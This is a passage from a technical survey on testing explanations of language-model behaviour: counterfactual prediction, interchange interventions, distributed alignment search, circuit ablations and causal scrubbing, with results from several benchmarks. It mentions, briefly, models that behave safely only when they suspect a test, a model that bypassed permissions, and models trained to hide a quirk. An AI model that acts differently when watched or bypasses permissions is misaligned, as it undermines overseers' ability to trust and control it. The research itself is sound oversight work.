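An account in ordinary language doesn't include numbers to compare with an observed effect, so researchers can instead test whether it helps a reader predict the model's output on changed inputs. This property is called *counterfactual simulatability*. The reader predicts once without the account and once with it, because some readers may predict well without it.

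Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In one study, 18 models made yes/no decisions about people described in tables, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained each decision. Five other models then predicted the decision for a similar person who differed in at most two features. The study measured how much the explanations improved these predictions, as a share of the possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. However, for most models tested, between 6% and 9% of explanations left all five predictors wrong, and for the smallest model the figure was about 15%. GPT-5.2, for instance, explained that it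 let a car drive straight into four men because it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

### CHIVE and the interpretability tools

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the same idea to odd behaviour in ordinary use. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
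2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently caused the error. The model often traced the arithmetic correctly and then stated the wrong range.

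Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original prompt and response and gave the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

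- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features, each with a short label.

The scores below are AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

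| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools clearly lowered Gemini's. Opus did no better when it made more tool calls or read more positions in the text. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and on a larger set of 4,433 claims that had not been filtered for quality.

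The tools did influence the predictions. With the NLA, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for 476 of 479 true claims, none of the descriptions Opus consulted stated that one caused the other.

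Some descriptions were misleading. When asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

### How much the null result shows

In a comment on the study's forum post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers explains why the test favours methods that use only inputs and outputs. The right answers all come from editing prompts, so the test covers only causes that an experimenter can edit. Tools that read activations should be most useful where no such edit is available. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested,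 and it is very hard to write a scenario that offers a chance of serious harm and also looks real.

The way CHIVE finds its edits probably biases the test further. An agent that saw only prompts and responses proposed every edit, so the data exclude any cause that would not occur to such a reader. Karvonen and colleagues also barred tools that intervene on the model, because intervening comes close to running the experiment itself. They note that the tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk. In those tests, the quirk often showed up in the activations as a concept missing from the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which of many features matters.

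The result still matters for how developers use these tools. Anthropic's safety reports have included statements such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out in their blog post that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it not viewed doing so as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that such claims are only "suggestive evidence" when they rest on tool outputs, and that reports should separate what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed. This seems right, because CHIVE gives no reason to think that a reader can infer the cause of a behaviour from a tool's description of an activation, even if the description is accurate.

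### The same response from different computations

Changing one concept at a time can miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a model's score for "negative" is 0.5 if a review contains "terrible" or "awful" or both, plus 0.4 if it contains "rude". With all three words, the score is 0.9. Removing only "terrible" or only "awful" leaves the score unchanged, because the other word is still there. Testing each word separately would therefore suggest that neither matters, although removing both lowers the score to 0.4.

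Standard measures disagree about such cases. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the score when only the words named by the explanation remain, so a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those words are removed, so a large drop is good. An explanation that names "terrible" has a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0, while one that names "rude" has 0.5 and 0.4, so the first is better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree in this way with a third measure.

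Even a complete set of input swaps would show only what a model responds to. One program might find the indirect object by crossing out every name that occurs twice. Another might count how often each name occurs and output the name that occurs once. The two programs store different intermediate quantities, but no change to the input can distinguish them because they give the same answer on every sentence of this kind.

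On LIBERTy's personal statements, changing the applicant's age moved GPT-4o's probabilities by 0.355 in total, compared with 0.613 for the DeBERTa model. Toker and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's later training made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details. GPT-4o may not represent the applicant's age, or it may represent it but suppress its influence. An auditor would want to know which, because suppression might fail on other prompts. GPT-4o's sensitivity to demographic details may already be uneven, since it reacted more strongly to race in the nurse interviews than any of the other four models did.

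The best-performing methods in all these tests also used no information about the model's internals. Matching uses only the model's outputs on other texts, and CHIVE's baseline uses only a transcript. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen3-8B would respond to edits, and it did as well as Qwen3-8B trained on the same data to predict its own responses. A good score on input swaps is therefore weak evidence for any claim about where or how a model computes its response.

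In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers train a small module to change the activations at one layer so that the model responds to the original prompt as it would to the edited one. If this works, a change at that layer is enough to produce the edit's effect. The edited prompt may still produce that effect through a different change, and testing this requires swapping activations inside the model.

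## Does swapping a concept inside the model do what the account predicts?

Researchers use *interchange interventions* to distinguish between computations that respond to edited prompts in the same way. An interchange intervention copies part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If an account specifies an intermediate step, it predicts exactly what the model should output after the swap.

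### One swap, step by step

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and an account says that it adds a and b first and then adds c. The account needs an *alignment map*, which says which part of the model's activations stands for the intermediate sum a + b. To test this with the base input (2, 3, 4) and the source input (1, 7, 5), a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the source input and record the chosen part of the activation. If the account is right, it stands for 1 + 7 = 8.
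2. Run the model on the base input up to the same layer, where the same part should stand for 2 + 3 = 5.
3. Overwrite that part with the recorded values and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the output.
5. Make the same swap in the account, which gives 8 + 4 = 12, and compare.

Without a swap, the model answers 9 for the base and 13 for the source, so 12 is an answer that neither input produces by itself. If the chosen part held something else, the output would usually be different:

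| What the swapped part holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 9 |
| a | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 |
| b | 2 + 7 + 4 = 13 |
| a + b | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| c | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| a + b + c | 13 |

One pair of inputs is not enough, since an output of 13 could mean that the part holds either b or the finished sum. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar adding machine to explain the ideal result, in which the account and the network agree for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable. Real networks rarely reach this ideal, so researchers report how often the two agree.

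### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the model's output equals the account's) / (all swaps tested)

Some swaps are too easy a test. If the source were (4, 1, 5), a + b would be 5, as in the base, so the account would predict no change. The model would pass even if the chosen part held no information.

Pairs for which the account predicts no change in output can inflate IIA considerably. Suppose 80 of 100 swaps succeed, including all 50 that required no change. Only 30 of the other 50, or 60%, succeeded. A swap that had no effect on the model would still score 50% overall, so an IIA of 80% is much weaker evidence for the account than it seems.

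Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked for where it stores the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. When they compared locations inside BERT, they counted only "impactful" pairs of inputs, meaning those where the swap changes the account's output. Probes found the relation at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

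Pairs for which the account predicts no change in output are still useful because they reveal swaps that damage something else. It is best to report their success rate separately from the rate for pairs where the account predicts a change.

### Learning which part to swap

A concept need not sit in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where true is 1 and false is 0. It has two neurons:

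h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both true. Under an account in which h1 represents p and h2 represents q, if p is false and q is true in the base input, and both are true in the source input, copying h1 from the source into the base should make the output true. But h1 from the source is 0.60 and h2 from the base is 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output stays false.

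The account's two variables do exist in this network, but each is spread over both neurons. If the researcher rotates the axes by 20 degrees, the coordinate along one new axis equals p and the coordinate along the other equals q. Swapping the first coordinate gives a sum of 1.88, and the output becomes true.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. The analyst chooses a layer and a number of directions, k, and the method replaces the base activation with

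base + R Rᵀ (source − base)

where the k columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. This copies the source's values along those directions and keeps the base's values along all others. DAS then adjusts R, step by step, to make the model's output after each swap more like the account's prediction. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for an account in which the network first compares the objects within each pair, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. DAS never got above 55% for a rival account in which the network stores the identity of the first object.

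These scores come from the same swaps that DAS was trained on, and each is the best of three runs. Because DAS is trained to maximize IIA, it could score well by exploiting coincidental patterns in the training pairs. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not beat chance in small networks, which supports the result above, but it did beat chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

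DAS can overfit when applied to a large language model because it has so many parameters to adjust. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a subspace with 4% as many dimensions has about 164 directions, so R contains roughly 670,000 adjustable numbers. An analyst therefore has to score the learned subspace on swaps that weren't used to train it, ideally with new inputs and not just new pairings of old ones.

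A perfect score may not mean that the model stores the concept being swapped. In a BERT model trained to judge pairs of sentences such as "a man is in a taxi" and "a man is in a car", DAS found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. A second rotation, however, split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the model may have stored only the words. The same split failed in the equality network, which suggests that that network does store the relation.

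### Changing one concept and sparing the others

Copying an entire activation from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris may well change the continent from Europe to Asia. It may also change the country and the language, so it doesn't show where the model keeps the continent. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, therefore score two things:

- *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia".
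- *Isolation* is the share of swaps that leave another attribute alone, averaged over the other attributes. "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French".

The overall score is the average of the two. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and tests each method either on entities it was not trained on or on new prompt wordings. The table gives the results for Llama2-7B, in percent:

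| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both goals | 60.1 | 65.6 |

RAVEL focuses on prompts that the model answers correctly, so leaving the model unchanged would score 100% on isolation and close to 0% on cause, which gives a baseline average of about 50%. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below this baseline, and even the best method beat the baseline by only 10 to 16 points. The autoencoder may have scored low partly because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, so swapping one feature slightly disturbs everything else.

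Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation. Ordinary DAS trains only for cause, and swapping the continent subspace it found also changed a city's time zone 62% of the time. Adding isolation to the training goal helped a good deal. Subspaces from early layers did not carry over to cities outside the training set, a failure that could not be seen in the training scores.

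No supervised method could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest this may reflect the model itself. That possibility is a problem for RAVEL's isolation score. If a model works out a city's continent from its country, swapping the country should change the continent too, but the score would count that as a failure.

### Intervention success and coherent text

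RAVEL checks short answers, but when a model writes freely, an intervention can introduce the intended concept and still make the text incoherent. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measure both effects in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They raise the strength of a feature, such as one for yoga, while the model continues an open-ended prompt. The *intervention success rate* is the share of continuations that mention the feature's topic, and another language model rates how coherent the continuations are.

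The experiment tested ten simple topics on 210 prompts. Stronger interventions succeeded more often up to a point, but eventually made the text incoherent. In one example, Gemma2-2b wrote sensibly about yoga retreats in Costa Rica at a moderate strength but repeated the word "yoga" over and over at a higher one. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how coherent the text is at the same strength.

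The best interpretability methods were generally the *logit lens*, which reads an activation as a set of scores for the next word, and a variant with a learned correction. They succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping coherence within one point of normal. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the interpretability methods.

The test suits the logit lens especially well because it counts specific words, and the lens raises the scores of those words. Bad labels hurt the results for sparse autoencoders. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes encoded beans. Probes classified held-out sentences with 100% accuracy, but steering the text with them took much larger edits, probably because they had learned incidental properties of their training sentences.

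A high success rate shows that a feature can push the model towards a topic. A successful swap is stronger evidence of what the feature normally does, because it uses a value the model computed for a real input and has to produce one particular answer. Large edits may also create states the model never reaches by itself.

### Which methods find the variables?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a shared set of tasks. In its causal-variable track, the researchers fix an account in advance, and each method is used to look for that account's variables in the model's activations.

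In one account of how a model answers multiple-choice questions, the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the right answer is in fourth place among A, B, C and D in the base, and in second place among M, N, O and P in the source. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer N.

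According to another account, the model uses a carry when it adds two-digit numbers. For 17 + 25, it carries a one and outputs 42. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should give 32.

The table shows IIA for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Selected" means the researchers trained a mask to choose which neurons, components or features to swap.

| Method | Answer position, science questions | Answer position, simple questions | Carried one | Continent of a city |
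|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Selected SAE features | 55 (67) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole activation | 47 (72) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

DAS does best, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions from the account itself. SAE features do worse than raw neurons in every column, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that they are no better than neurons across the whole benchmark, which agrees with RAVEL. But this finding concerns variables that researchers chose in advance, and an SAE might still help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

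The scores need different baselines. For the continent, half of the swaps should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would score 50%. Swapping the whole activation scores barely more than that. For the carried 1, a swap with no effect would score about 25%. The answer letter, which the table leaves out, is almost too easy a test. Swapping the whole activation at the best layer scored 100% on the science questions, because by that layer the activation already contains the answer.

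The poor results for the carried 1 do not refute the account. Llama may add in some other way, or it may store the carry in a form that none of these methods can find. A low IIA is evidence against the combination of an account and a particular alignment map, and the same account might score higher with a better map.

The benchmark also includes the indirect object task, where the account predicts a logit difference instead of a word. According to the account, certain heads in GPT-2 small pass on two signals, one for the repeated name's identity and one for its position. The best mean squared errors were 2.08 and 2.20, or a typical error of about 1.5. That is large compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their own sentences.

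A public competition followed later in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered the competition's track on this problem, with two extensions of DAS that use nonlinear functions during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, average IIA rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country, but the method tested on the carried one in arithmetic did not improve on DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that more controls are needed, because a very flexible alignment map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

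### Swaps between different tasks

If an account says that a model uses the same step in two tasks, researchers can test it by swapping that step between the tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that the model's activations for the months form a circle. The model might answer by moving six steps around this circle, or it might compute 6 + 8 = 14, as in ordinary addition, and only later turn 14 into February.

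They first used DAS to find where the steps happen. If the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", swapping the starting month should give December, two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps succeeded nearly 100% of the time on test pairs. Just after it, the rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer month began to work. The model therefore seems to combine the starting month and the number of months in that MLP.

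Swaps within the months task can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September. So Feucht and colleagues copied activations from months questions into plain addition problems. If the model had only moved around a circle, 9 and 21 should have had the same effect. Instead, the model output different numbers, which matched the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases. This figure includes answers that were too high by 100, such as 114 instead of 14.

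The opposite swap also worked. Copying the activation for "6+8=" into a months question made the model answer "February". Such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers comparable months questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

The account also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the researchers took activations from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly and copied them into addition problems, the correct sum appeared 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. MIB excludes questions that the model gets wrong, so it could not have shown this.

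This is stronger evidence than a high IIA on one task, because the two accounts predicted different results and only one was right. The success rates show that even this account leaves a good share of the swaps unexplained.

### What a partial score means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an account with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. IIA alone can't settle this. If the account is exactly right for 84% of inputs, and a swap succeeds only when both the base and the source are among them, IIA is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%. But IIA could also be 71% if failures were spread so evenly that the account wasn't reliable for any large group of inputs.

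Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, the task in the worked example above. Up to layer 4, swaps of a, b or c alone worked well, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only swaps of the complete sum worked. In between, the account in which the model adds a and b first did better than those that start with another pair, but it was only partly accurate. Within the same layer, the model seems to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

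Their solution is to combine accounts. One account might cover some inputs, a second might cover others, and a trivial account, whose only claim is that the model computes the answer, covers the rest. The trivial account had an IIA of 100% in every layer but explains nothing, so they report both IIA and *strength*, the share of inputs that a nontrivial account covers.

The method assigns inputs to accounts by testing swaps between every pair of inputs under each account. An algorithm then finds the largest group on which any account reaches a chosen IIA, removes that group, and repeats on the rest. Because the grouping uses the same swaps that determine the score, it describes where each account fits but doesn't explain why. A rule such as "the model adds a and b first when a is small" would be a stronger claim, because testing could show it to be false.

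Combining accounts helped most when Pîslar and colleagues required high accuracy. On a second task, evaluating 64 logical expressions, single accounts covered at most half of the inputs when the required IIA was 100%, while one combination covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the required IIA was only 80%, every account they compared covered all 64 inputs. These included accounts based on two different ways of evaluating the expressions, so requiring 80% did not distinguish between those two algorithms.

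## What do ablations show about which parts of a model matter?

Many accounts specify which parts of a model carry out a task, but not what each part computes. Without a concept to swap, researchers usually test these accounts by ablating some components and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Whether a circuit is enough and whether it is needed

If a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit and the model still does the task, the circuit is *sufficient*. If the researcher ablates the circuit itself and the model stops doing the task, the circuit is *necessary*. A model with only two parts, A and B, shows that neither property implies the other:

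| How the model works | Performance with only A | Performance without A |
|---|---|---|
| A does the task alone | full | none |
| A and B can each do the task | full | full |
| A and B must work together | none | none |

Most researchers measure performance by the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, turn it into two standard scores:

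faithfulness = (circuit alone − empty) / (full model − empty)

completeness = (model without the circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

The "empty" model has every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 for the empty one, 2.7 for the circuit alone and 0.3 for the model without the circuit. The full model is 4 above the empty one and the circuit is 3.2 above it, so faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8. The model without the circuit is 0.8 above the empty one, so completeness is 0.8/4, or 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. This faithfulness score is much narrower than causal faithfulness, because it only compares the circuit and the model on how far the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's.

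The whole model trivially scores 1 and 0, so researchers add a third criterion, *minimality*, which requires that a circuit have no unnecessary parts. Arora and colleagues found small circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, were nearly perfect on both scores. They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 others.

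Elsewhere, the two tests have given very different verdicts on the same circuit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for circuits in image classifiers, made either of neurons or of sparse autoencoder features. These are the results for one classifier, averaged over a range of circuit sizes:

| Circuit | Behaviour kept by the circuit alone | Behaviour lost without the circuit |
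|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 81.0% |
| Neurons with the highest estimated importance | 23.0% | 95.2% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% |
| Features chosen by the improved method | 94.1% | 99.6% |

Removing the neurons identified as important destroyed almost all of the behaviour, but removing random neurons also destroyed 81% of it, so a high necessity score means little without comparing it to a random circuit's score. When only the important neurons were kept, they did no better than random ones.

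### Backup components

Necessity tests can also make a component look less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the remaining name in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had been doing little took over the copying, an effect researchers call *self-repair*.

Suppose one head supplies 2.0 of a logit difference of 3.5, and a backup head supplies an extra 1.8 when the first is ablated. The backup makes up 90% of the loss, so the total falls by only 0.2, or 6%, although the first head was supplying more than half of it. The ablation correctly shows that the model can work without the head, but it understates how much the head contributes when the model runs normally.

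Wang and colleagues used a stricter form of completeness, which requires that removing any group of components have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. This test can reveal missing backups. If a circuit includes the copying heads but not their backups, removing the copying heads ruins the circuit but barely affects the full model. A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million possible groups, so researchers can only check a sample.

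Some self-repair may result from the kind of ablation used. A model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, could learn to use part C whenever part B outputs zero. The model would then use C when B is zero-ablated, and B would look unimportant. If B were instead given its activation from another input, the model would not use C, and performance would suffer.

Barez and colleagues note that redundant pathways make it hard in practice for a circuit to be strictly necessary and sufficient. Components outside the circuit may also handle unusual cases that the test inputs don't include.

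### MIB's two circuit measures

A circuit can score above 1 on faithfulness if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, some attention heads lower the logit of the name that the copying heads raise. A faithfulness score of 1.3 is good for someone looking for components that help with the task, but bad for someone who wants to describe what the model does.

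Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures in MIB's circuit track. Both start from a curve showing how faithfulness changes as the circuit grows from none of the model's connections to all of them:

- The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a constant faithfulness of 1. Zero is best.

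Suppose two methods for finding circuits differ only at one size:

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| **CMD** | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The circuit that scores 1.3 makes method B better on CPR and worse on CMD. Only CMD measures how closely the circuits match the model.

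Real circuits can overshoot much further. In the 2025 competition based on MIB, Arad and colleagues report a best CPR of 2.43 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. That implies a CMD of at least 1.43, yet the same method has a reported CMD of 0.03, so the two scores must come from different circuits. This is possible because a method can rank connections by how much they help or by the size of their effect in either direction. A method's reported CPR and CMD therefore may not describe the same circuit.

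### Which methods find the best circuits?

The most direct way to find a circuit is to ablate each connection separately and keep those with the largest effects. This is slow, so *attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = slope × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The slope says how fast the logit difference changes as the activation changes. It can differ along the way from one activation to the other, so a refinement called *integrated gradients* averages it over several steps. *Information flow routes* do without interventions and keep a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. The table gives CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues, where lower is better:

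| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B, simple questions | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ablating each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
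| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The attribution methods do far better than random circuits on every task, though the margin is smaller on hard science questions. Information flow routes, the only method here that doesn't estimate causal effects, does worse than random circuits in two columns.

The competition brought small improvements. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. The second team's method matched or beat the best earlier CMD on four of the nine combinations of model and task it entered, but scored 0.45 on Llama's simple questions, far worse than plain attribution patching. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. RelP makes the model's nonlinear steps linear before computing the slope.

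A method can have a very low CMD even if its small circuits, the ones people can hope to read, are unfaithful. Four of MIB's ten circuit sizes contain 1% of the connections or fewer. If the circuits at those four sizes had zero faithfulness and every larger circuit were perfect, CMD would be only about 0.015. A method whose circuits have zero faithfulness at every size up to 50% scores 0.75, about the same as random circuits. An analyst who wants to present one small circuit should report that circuit's faithfulness.

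### Predicted and observed effect sizes

Ablating connections one at a time measures each one's effect exactly, but the resulting circuits for Qwen were poor. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may be part of the reason. They also note that the effects of separate ablations may not predict the effect of removing many connections at once. With self-repair, for example, removing a head and its backup together does far more damage than you would expect from removing each alone.

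A more demanding test is to use an account to predict the size of an effect before measuring it. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting both the correlation between predictions and observations and the *effect-size error*, the average absolute difference between them. Suppose the predicted drops in logit difference from three ablations are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and the actual drops are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.06. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the error is 0.21 because every prediction is two-thirds too high. Correlation is enough for ranking components, but anyone who wants to know how much an ablation will change the logit difference needs the error.

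Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make such a test part of their definition of an interpretable model. Their *agreement* condition is

|observed change in logit − predicted change in logit| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a stated tolerance. The prediction must come from the explanation alone, without running the changed model. A second condition, *validity*, requires that training prepared the model for the kind of change being made. Otherwise, the observed effect may only show how the model reacts to a strange input.

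Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition by design for its concepts. Just before the output, it splits its internal state into named concepts and a remainder, and each word's logit is the sum of the contributions from these parts. If "sports" contributes 1.2 to the logit for "goal", removing that contribution lowers the logit by exactly 1.2.

This guarantee covers only the last step of the computation. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers identified the text as being about sports. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the label may also be incomplete. A variable called "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the predicted effect would still be exact. In an ordinary model, many nonlinear steps may follow the ablated component, so researchers have to measure the error in the prediction.

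### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an account's claims about each component, which a circuit's faithfulness score does not do. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It replaces a component's activations with those from other inputs wherever this should be harmless according to the account. For example, if a component is supposed to detect only whether a number is even, its activation for 4 should work just as well when the input is 10.

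Redwood Research illustrates the method with a model that takes three numbers. According to the account, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either answer is yes. The third number and part C don't matter. One round of the test could go as follows:

1. Draw an input, such as (5, 6, 7). D's answer should be yes.
2. Draw another input for which D's answer should be yes, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A should answer yes and B no.
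3. Draw separate inputs for A and B that should give those same answers, such as (9, 2, 1) for A and (1, 2, 8) for B.
4. Run A with the first number from its input, 9, and take the other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for B with its second number, 2.
5. Run C on a random input.
6. Combine the activations of A, B and C, run the rest of the model, and score the output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

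The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss with the original model's. If the account is right, the loss should hardly change. Geiger and colleagues point out that the method intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit, whereas an ordinary sufficiency test changes only the parts outside it.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model that checks whether brackets balance. Scores ranged from 0%, for a loss as bad as with shuffled answers, to 100%, for an unchanged loss. An account of which heads matter, with details of how two of them work, scored 88%. Adding details about a third head lowered the score to 72%. Testing the full account meant combining activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, so many small errors could add up.

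For *induction*, where a model continues "A B … A" with "B", the standard simple account recovered 35%. Revising the account to let information travel along extra paths raised this to 86%. A less specific account can therefore score higher. The account that the model simply turns inputs into outputs allows no replacements and scores 100%, so scores are comparable only between accounts that are about equally specific.

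### Wrong accounts that causal scrubbing can miss

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three related tests and full causal abstraction as the strictest. Scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the behaviour. Interchange interventions can also test whether changing a variable's value changes the output as predicted.

Several kinds of wrong account can therefore pass:

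- An account may confuse two features that always occur together in the data, such as the repeated name and the subject in the indirect object task.
- An account may leave out components that hold back a useful shortcut. On inputs where the shortcut works, scrubbing these components improves performance, which can hide other gaps in the account.
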